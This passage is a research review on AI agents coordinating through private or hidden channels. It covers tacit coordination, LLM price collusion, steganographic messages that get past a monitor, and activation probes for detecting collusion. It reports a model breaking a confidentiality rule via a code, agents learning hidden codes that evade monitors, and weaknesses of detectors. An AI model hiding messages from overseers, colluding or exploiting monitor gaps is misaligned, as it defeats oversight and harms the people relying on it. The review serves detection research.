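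The researchers gave the schemers their hidden goal, so the experiment can't show how often agents would develop one. It also can't show whether agents from different companies would recognise each other as easily, because the schemers were copies of one model.

### From offered channels to improvised ones

An agent that accepts a channel is in a similar position to one that finds an existing message board. The high acceptance rates in Liar's Bar may therefore help explain why a board like OpenAI's grows, but they provide very little evidence about why an agent would create one.

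The offer also gave agents a list of possible partners and an explanation of what they could gain by working together. On OpenAI's server, agents had to work both out for themselves, and most of them apparently never used the board.

The agents' incentives also differed. Liar's Bar rewards players for outscoring one another, and an agent may treat a secret alliance as a move in a game about lying. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and weren't competing. Neither the alliances in Liar's Bar nor the help OpenAI's agents gave one another is good evidence of how agents would behave under the other set of incentives.

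The unprompted version of the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues is the closest of these tests to an improvised channel, because nobody told the agents what to use the secret channel for. There was no reliable change in what the agents gained, whereas some messages on the July board clearly changed what their readers did. The results may differ because the agents dividing up tasks could already discuss everything in public, so a second channel gave them little new information. The July agents had few other ways to reach one another, and many had tasks they couldn't complete alone.

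The choice of model also matters. The agents that played Liar's Bar ran on models with only seven or eight billion parameters and sometimes lost track of who their opponents were. The internal research model was far more capable, and OpenAI had trained it to collaborate. A stronger model might run an alliance much better, but it might also be quicker to recognise that it shouldn't join one. The tests of newer models covered only whether they would accept the tools and admit to it afterwards, so they don't show which is more likely.

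A closer test would give agents a task that is easier with information another agent has, and storage that both can reach, but no offer and no named partner. The shared-folder experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues came close to this, and no agent in it wrote the first note.

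## Experiments on coordination without conversation

Agents can coordinate without a private channel. In several experiments, agents that couldn't hold a conversation still made matching choices, settled on shared names or kept prices high. An investigator who saw only the results might have assumed the agents were talking.

Copies of one model can sometimes cooperate just by reasoning about each other. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games without communication. Each model's only information about the other players was that they were running the same model. The researchers compared the scores with those from a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. In two-player games, two leading models consistently beat the equilibrium scores, while most open-weight models made smaller and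 less reliable gains. Results were much weaker in teams of four or more, so this ability probably explains little of what hundreds of agents did on OpenAI's July board.

Models can also match one another's answers by choosing whatever stands out. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told simply to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the order.

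### Ten numbers instead of words

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would turn plain numbers into a code. Pairs of GPT-4o agents played four games in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating is always the player's best choice in Harmony and never in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, the best choice is to match the other player, and in Snowdrift it is to do the opposite.

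The researchers made each agent either cooperative or selfish and did not tell it which type its partner was. In some games the agents exchanged messages in English, and in others they exchanged nothing. In a third set, the researchers told them to communicate by sending ten numbers, which had no agreed meaning. For comparison, some agents wrote ten numbers for no stated purpose, and others received random numbers from a computer. The numbers were either decimal or hexadecimal (base 16).

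Each combination of personalities played 50 single-round games and 20 ten-round games under every condition. The table covers the ten-round games. The first column of figures measures how evenly the agents used the available numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 1 meaning perfectly even use. The second is the correlation, over the ten rounds and across games, between cooperation under that condition and cooperation when agents could use English.

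| What the agents exchanged | Evenness of the numbers | Correlation with play in English |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal numbers meant as messages | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Hexadecimal numbers meant as messages | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Decimal numbers with no purpose | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Hexadecimal numbers with no purpose | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Random decimal numbers from a computer | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Random hexadecimal numbers from a computer | 0.99 | 0.30 |
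| Nothing | – | 0.44 |

The instruction to communicate had a clear effect on what the agents wrote, especially in decimal, but that doesn't mean their partners understood the messages. Very repetitive messages can't carry much information, and in the ten-round version of Harmony, 83% of the decimal numbers were 5.

In the single-round version of all four games, the most common decimal number was the payoff or penalty each player would get if both cooperated. Two copies of GPT-4o reading the same list of payoffs could both write that number without either decoding the other's message.

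The numbers also had little effect on how the agents played. The correlation was 0.49 with decimal messages and 0.44 with no messages, a difference that could easily be noise over ten rounds. In the ten-round games, cooperation was similar whether the numbers were meant as messages or were random, and it was generally lower than with English.

Buscemi and colleagues conclude that restricting natural language may not be enough to prevent coordination. The result with no messages supports this better than the results with number codes, because it suggests that much of the agents' behaviour came from the games' incentives. The researchers chose GPT-4o, an old model, because it plays such games predictably, and a more capable model might make better use of ten numbers.

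### Names that spread from pair to pair

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes an early experiment on shared names. The researchers repeatedly paired two agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters as a "name", and the pair gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see what had happened in its last five turns, but did not know that it belonged to a population.

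With three of the four models, the whole population was using the same letter by about round 15. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. In a test with only two options, agents that matched on their first turn kept their choice 99% of the time, and those that failed to match switched 97% of the time. Successful choices can therefore spread from one pair to the next.

Each agent could see what its partners had chosen, so information did pass between them, but only through the moves of the game. No agent proposed a rule to the others. The researchers also rewarded matching, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would look for a shared name without that incentive.

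Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first turn. Flint and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with pairs of competing words. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), the group's preference grew stronger in larger populations, and above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. Two large groups with no contact could therefore end up with the same convention, so similar habits among agents on two message boards are weak evidence that the groups were in touch.

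*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) extended the game to groups of different models from seven families. The stronger model's name became dominant. The paper attributes this to models' tendency to repeat whichever name is most common in their memory, which larger models do more consistently.

Researchers dispute what the original experiment showed. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that models could produce the same results because they had learned about the naming game in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a model may recognise a game and still follow its instructions literally, and that different models favour different names. The dispute matters less for detecting private channels, because under either explanation the agents reached agreement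 without discussing it.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to do so. If each expects that cutting its price would start a price war, each may keep its price where it is. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is hard to challenge under antitrust law, which generally requires an agreement.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could keep prices high without communicating. The programs punished a rival's price cut and then returned to the high price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was the first well-known study of this behaviour in language models. Its two GPT-4 agents, told only to maximise long-run profit, soon charged more than competing sellers would. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that small changes to the prompt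 could substantially change how far prices rose.

More recent studies examine when this happens. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told some DeepSeek-R1 agents to maximise profit over a long period ("patient" agents) and others to care mainly about immediate profit ("impatient" agents).

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient | About 0% |
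| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two, one with less data about the market | 7% |
| Two patient, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The two patient sellers charged more than the two impatient ones, which is good evidence that the agents were responding to the prospect of future profit. If the model just tended to name high prices, the impatient sellers should have charged more too. Neither pair could exchange messages.

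Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied markets with four sellers. Each could see all four prices from the last 20 rounds, but could not send messages. A seller earned about 0.08 per round at the competitive price and 0.20 if all four charged the monopoly price, the one that earns them the most together. Lee measured collusion as the share of this gap that the sellers captured:

collusion index = (average profit − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08)

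An average profit of 0.14 gives an index of 0.5. Sellers had a strong incentive to undercut each other, since a seller that cut its price from the monopoly level of 2.05 to 1.50 could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 if the others stayed at 2.05.

When all four sellers used the same model, the average index was 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.24 for a small DeepSeek model and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano. The GPT figure was negative because the sellers' prices often drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed hard.

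Some of the high prices seem to have come from habit. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00. The agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, but they earned less than half of what they would have earned by competing. They had merely started at the same price and stopped adjusting it, though a regulator who saw four identical high prices might suspect a cartel.

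The threat of a price war also seems to have been fairly weak once a market had settled. After round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut them, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time.

The agents' own descriptions were unreliable too. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended close to the competitive price, but agents in those markets described the result as tacit collusion. Lee used each company's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, so more capable models might behave differently.

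### A test for agents that complement each other

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests for coordination between agents that do different things. The test uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables X and Y, it is:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X = x and Y = y, and the sum covers every combination of values. The result is in bits. If X and Y are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x) × p(y), so every logarithm is zero, and so is the mutual information.

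Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows only A's choice learns nothing about the outcome. Each combination of A's choice and the outcome has probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so the mutual information between them is zero. The same is true for B.

The two choices together determine the outcome. The four possible combinations of choices each have probability 1/4, and each leads to an outcome that has probability 1/2 overall. The mutual information is therefore 4 × 1/4 × log₂ [(1/4) / (1/4 × 1/2)] = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The pair provides one bit of information about the outcome that neither choice provides alone, which is called *synergy*.

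But A and B were only tossing coins. The bit came from the rule that determined the outcome, not from coordination between the agents, so a test for synergy needs a careful baseline.

Riedl's main score applies a similar idea over time:

score = I(group's result now; group's next result) − the sum of I(each agent's choice now; group's next result)

A positive score means the group's result predicts its next result better than the sum of the agents' separate contributions does. The score can miss coordination. If two agents always do the same thing, the sum counts the same information twice, which can make the score negative.

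Riedl tested coordination without conversation in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of their group or see one another's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all behave alike usually fail at this task. If their guesses must add up to 243, ten agents that all guess 24 reach 240, and ten that all guess 25 reach 250. They can alternate between these guesses forever, because some of them need to guess 24 and others 25.

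Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The basic prompt was to start in the middle of the range and follow the feedback. The second added an invented persona for each agent. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what others might guess and adjust to complement them.

Groups succeeded about equally often with all three prompts, but the personas made agents differ more consistently from one another, and the third prompt increased this further. With the third prompt, the guesses of three agents taken together also helped predict the group's next error, which they did not do reliably with the other two prompts.

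The evidence for synergy itself is less clear. About 3.5% of the individual groups passed the main test at the 5% significance level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected to pass by chance. The result became highly significant only when Riedl combined all the groups. One of the stricter checks accounted for what agents would do if they followed the feedback mechanically, and only the groups with the third prompt passed it.

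The third prompt's effect shows that a group can become better coordinated without any messages between its members, through feedback that all ten agents received. But the prompt told the agents to complement each other, so the effect doesn't show that they would have tried to do so unasked.

### Telling a habit, a cue and a signal apart

When agents act alike, they may share a habit, respond to the same cue or receive a real signal from one another. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the agents still agree:

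| Change | Shared habit | Common cue | Real signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the channel | Agreement stays | Agreement stays | Agreement falls |
| Swap in messages from another group | Agreement stays | Agreement stays | Agreement falls |
| Give each agent unrelated inputs | Agreement stays | Agreement falls | Agreement mostly stays |
| Mix different models | Agreement usually falls | Depends on whether the models use the cue in the same way | Depends on whether the models understand each other |

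Cutting the channel gives a baseline, like the 52% of matches expected by chance in the earlier example with four options. But it also removes text that an agent would otherwise have read and thought about. Shuffling the messages between groups avoids this problem, because every agent still receives a realistic message, though not one about its own situation.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studies agents that pass on their internal numerical states instead of text. On one set of 60 maths problems, adding this channel raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 15 percentage points. But a message about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points came from what the message contained about the problem at hand. With so few problems, the true size of that 6.7-point effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 12.5 points.

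On an easier set of problems, the channel had two opposing effects that nearly cancelled out. A message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and the right content added back 5.2, for a net loss of one point. A simple comparison of accuracy with the channel on and off would have shown only the net loss.

Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one the receiver had produced itself. If the receiver does equally well with its own message, it may have needed more time to think rather than another agent's help. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) adds controls with blank and random messages. Buscemi and colleagues included a control with random numbers in their number experiment, but apparently did not give one pair's numbers to a different pair. Doing so would show whether the agents were reading the numbers as messages.

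Agents can still share a cue when their inputs differ slightly. Ezaki and colleagues found that agents given the same identification number were often unanimous. They also gave each agent a different number created in the same millisecond, but these numbers began with the same digits because they recorded the time. About 95% of the GPT-6 Sol agents then chose to take part, when a third would have been best. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently didn't fully solve the problem either. With one shared number, 61% of the GPT-6 Sol groups were still unanimous, compared with the 18% expected from independent choices.

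Mixing models weakens shared habits but may not remove them. When Ballestero and colleagues paired different models without rewarding matches, their choices matched 36% of the time on average, compared with 58% for copies of the same model. With a reward, the rates were 52% and 72%. Ezaki and colleagues found that different models can also respond to a cue in the same way. Given the same identification numbers, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, compared with the 53% expected by chance.

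In Lee's markets, the effect of mixing models depended on which models were mixed. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached a collusion index of 0.92, higher than either model reached alone. With one seller from each of the four companies, the index was only 0.02.

If agreement falls when models are mixed, the copies may have shared a habit or understood each other's messages better. Repeating both tests without the channel can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose copies agree 90% of the time with a channel and 60% without it, while mixed groups agree 50% of the time with it and 40% without it. The channel adds 30 percentage points for the copies but only 10 for the mixed groups, which suggests that the copies made better use of the messages. If it added 10 points for both, the difference in agreement between the two groups would probably come from the copies' shared habit.

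## Messages hidden in ordinary text

The strongest version of the claim about private channels is that agents pass each other information in text that looks innocent to everyone else. If they can, an overseer could read every message on a provided channel and still miss that information. Such messages would be much harder to detect than those on the July board, most of which were in readable English, or the slang in Emergence AI's towns, which reviewers at least knew they didn't understand.

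### What a hidden message needs

The sender and receiver need a shared scheme that links secrets to wordings. The sender has to follow it while still writing sensible text, and the receiver has to recover the secret from that text. Both also need a reason to hide their messages.

Motwani and colleagues show how ordinary incentives could lead agents to hide their messages. Suppose two agents each earn 6 points by working honestly and 10 by colluding, but lose 8 if an overseer catches them colluding. Open collusion then earns 2 points, while collusion through hidden messages earns 10 if nobody notices. Hiding messages therefore earns the most points, even if neither agent wants to deceive anyone. But if nobody punishes collusion, open messages also earn 10 and are easier to write.

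The amount of hidden information depends on how many wordings the sender can choose from. A choice among eight equally likely wordings carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers can identify one of eight options. If the sender uses one wording half the time and divides the rest evenly among the other seven, the average falls to about 2.4 bits. It falls further if the receiver makes mistakes.

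At three bits per message, a password of ten random lower-case letters (about 47 bits) would take 16 messages, and a file of 1,000 bytes would take 2,667. Hidden wording would be a very slow way to send files like those on the July board, but an agent needs only one bit to tell another whether to go ahead with a plan.

### What GPT-4 could do

Motwani and colleagues, who introduced the term "secret collusion", tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the skills it requires.

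GPT-4 did best, but its results were modest. It chose the same simple scheme as a copy of itself about 56% of the time, and the same complex scheme about 16%. A sender and receiver got a message past an overseer in about 26% of attempts.

In a separate demonstration, GPT-4 played an investment adviser that had inside information and instructions not to share it. It refused to do so until the researchers gave it knowledge that the user also had and the overseer supposedly lacked. GPT-4 then used that knowledge to pass on the inside information in code. This shows that a model may break a rule when detection seems unlikely, but the researchers had supplied the basis for the code, and the recipient was a person rather than another AI agent.

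Motwani and colleagues concluded that models at the time could not use advanced steganography, and that monitoring and standard security would probably contain the risk. They also warned that abilities had risen quickly with GPT-4.

### Learning a code by trial and error

Newer models still have difficulty agreeing on a scheme for hiding messages. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that separate agents often chose the same broad kind of scheme but almost never matched on every detail.

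However, agents that work together repeatedly may not need to agree in advance. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a simulated security incident. One of four network connections was malicious, and only one agent, the sender, knew which. The sender summarized a public report that contained no clue to the answer, and the other agent, the receiver, chose a connection to block. The pair scored if the receiver chose correctly, but the sender had instructions to keep its finding confidential.

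A monitor checked each summary before delivery. After each of 60 rounds, both agents learned whether the receiver had been right. The receiver and the monitor always ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, while the sender varied:

| Sender | Final messages delivered | Correct choices (25% expected by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 36.9% |
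| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 3.8% |

Sonnet scored below chance because the monitor blocked nearly all its final messages, and a blocked message counted as a wrong choice. Opus communicated successfully in only three of its ten games.

The evidence that Sol's wording carried the secret is very strong. When Dineen and colleagues replaced Sol's final messages with ones Sol had written for a different connection, the receiver chose that other connection in all 160 tests. Without its memory of earlier rounds, the receiver was right only 26% of the time, so it had learned from those rounds how to interpret Sol's messages in particular.

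Accuracy can be converted into bits. If p is the share of correct choices and the errors fall evenly on the other three options, each message carries:

bits = 2 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p) / 3]

At 98.8% accuracy this gives about 1.9 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for a choice among four.

When another agent reworded Sol's final messages, accuracy fell by about half, to 45%, but the information per message fell by over 90%, to about 0.14 bits. In three new games with rewording from the first round, the agents learned to communicate despite it and finished with accuracies of 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%.

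These results show that some 2026 models can develop a hidden code without anyone giving them one. But the conditions helped a great deal. The agents earned a reward for passing on the secret, had the same four options every time, and got feedback after each attempt. The monitor judged each message without any record of earlier rounds.

An overseer with those records might do much better. In a related experiment, Dineen and colleagues worked out a code from a sender's later messages and the true secrets, then used it to decode the sender's fourth-round messages more accurately than the receiver had at the time. A company that keeps its agents' messages and knows what they were supposed to keep secret could try a similar check.

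### Looking inside the models

Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A small classifier called a probe can learn which activation patterns tend to accompany collusion.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a set of tests for detecting collusion between agents. Its core has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance. In each scenario, four agents discuss a decision and vote on it. In the colluding version, some of them first agree privately to steer the vote towards a particular option.

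The probe gives each agent a score, and several methods combine the scores. One subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.2, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. A large gap suggests two agents are colluding, but this method assumes the overseer knows how many colluders to expect.

Rose and colleagues report results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. All four models they tested reached 1.00 on the core scenarios.

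The researchers then tried the probes on unfamiliar cases, including a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. AI judges that read only the conversation could not separate the colluding games from the honest ones. After seeing a few examples, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20.

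*ИИ-агенты изобрели тайный язык для карточного сговора* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news story, is apparently about this experiment. According to its headline, agents invented a secret language to collude at cards and fooled the monitoring system. The agents made up their own signals, but the researchers had told them to collude and given them a private channel to agree on the signals first. The signals got past the judges that read the conversation, but not the probes.

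The probes did worse on six other kinds of unfamiliar scenario, such as sabotaging a code review. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs on one model, Llama-3.1-70B. If an overseer used it on 10,000 conversations, 10 of which involved collusion, it would catch about 4 of the 10 and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 27 would be real.

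Even the 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain, because there were only 36 honest runs in these scenarios and 20 in the blackjack test. One false alarm in 20 runs would be a rate of 5%, and a detector that raises none in 20 runs could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 14%.

### Told to collude, or choosing to?

NARCBench has a more basic problem. The colluders had instructions to collude and the honest agents did not, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. (A note in their prompts said that they had decided to refuse.)

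A probe trained with NARCBench's method did about as well as guessing at separating these refusers from real colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also had 1,900 honest runs, enough to measure a 1% false-alarm rate reliably. At that rate, the probe caught only 6% of attempts at collusion before the vote.

The researchers trained a better probe by including refusers among its examples of innocent behaviour. It caught 86% of attempts, but still relied mostly on the instructions. When they removed the instructions from the text the model was processing, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. They had not trained the probe on colluders' or refusers' messages with the instructions removed, which may explain some of the drop.

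Mohsin and Rahman did not retest the blackjack game, but its near-perfect scores could have the same explanation. The distinction matters for cases like OpenAI's, where nobody instructed the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on one such case, in which pairs of agents could approve each other's work but couldn't check it properly. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. It isn't clear that the agents were deliberately colluding, since some may have just misjudged the work.

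Some evidence suggests that probes can detect a decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. With the instructions removed, the probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. It caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is useful but far from the near-perfect detection that the first results seemed to show.

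### Subliminal learning is not a conversation

Some research on hidden signals between models concerns training, not messages between running agents. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In a case from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those lists. The student sometimes shows a fondness for cats too, although nothing in the lists refers to them.

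Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between the two models. If the student starts with the same internal settings as the teacher, learning to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its settings towards the teacher's in other ways.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that similarity between teacher and student matters a lot but isn't essential. They compared students trained on the teacher's numbers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% of students were more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than any control student was. Among these, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting settings and saw their training data in a different order, the figures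 were 19% and 0.8 points.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training a whole model, so LoRA can't fully explain it.

Subliminal learning meets few of the requirements for a hidden conversation. The teacher model doesn't choose a message for the student model to decode. The student changes only because someone trains it on the teacher's output, whereas reading a message board doesn't change an agent's internal settings. The training passes on a general tendency, such as a liking for cats, rather than a particular password or plan.

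Training a new model on an older one's output could affect how agents coordinate later. The new model may pick up some of the older one's habits, and agents running on the two models may then act alike. That similarity would come from shared habits and would not be evidence that the agents were in contact.

### Hidden messages outside experiments

There appears to be no published case of AI agents hiding messages in ordinary text outside an experiment. Some files on the July board may have been encrypted, but encrypted files look like scrambled data rather than ordinary text.

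Finding no hidden messages is fairly good evidence that there were none only if investigators would probably have caught them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the agents in an incident used hidden messages, and investigators then find none. If the investigators would have caught such messages 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would have caught them only 10% of the time, it falls only to about 9%.

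The July investigation probably falls between these cases. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, where agents planning a code might well have discussed it. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, which gave them a reason to hide their plans, yet they kept posting those plans in readable English. This is modest evidence that they weren't relying on hidden messages. But AI agents did most of the reading for METR, and a code like the one Sol developed could be hard to spot in any single message.

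Other searches provide weaker evidence. The study of the German wiki was done without access to the agents' chains of thought, and Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for break-ins rather than hidden messages.

A better search would test whether a message's exact wording affects the agent that reads it. Investigators could reword a message without changing its meaning, run the same agent several times with each version, and see whether its choices change. OpenAI could still do this for the July agents because it has saved versions of the internal research model.
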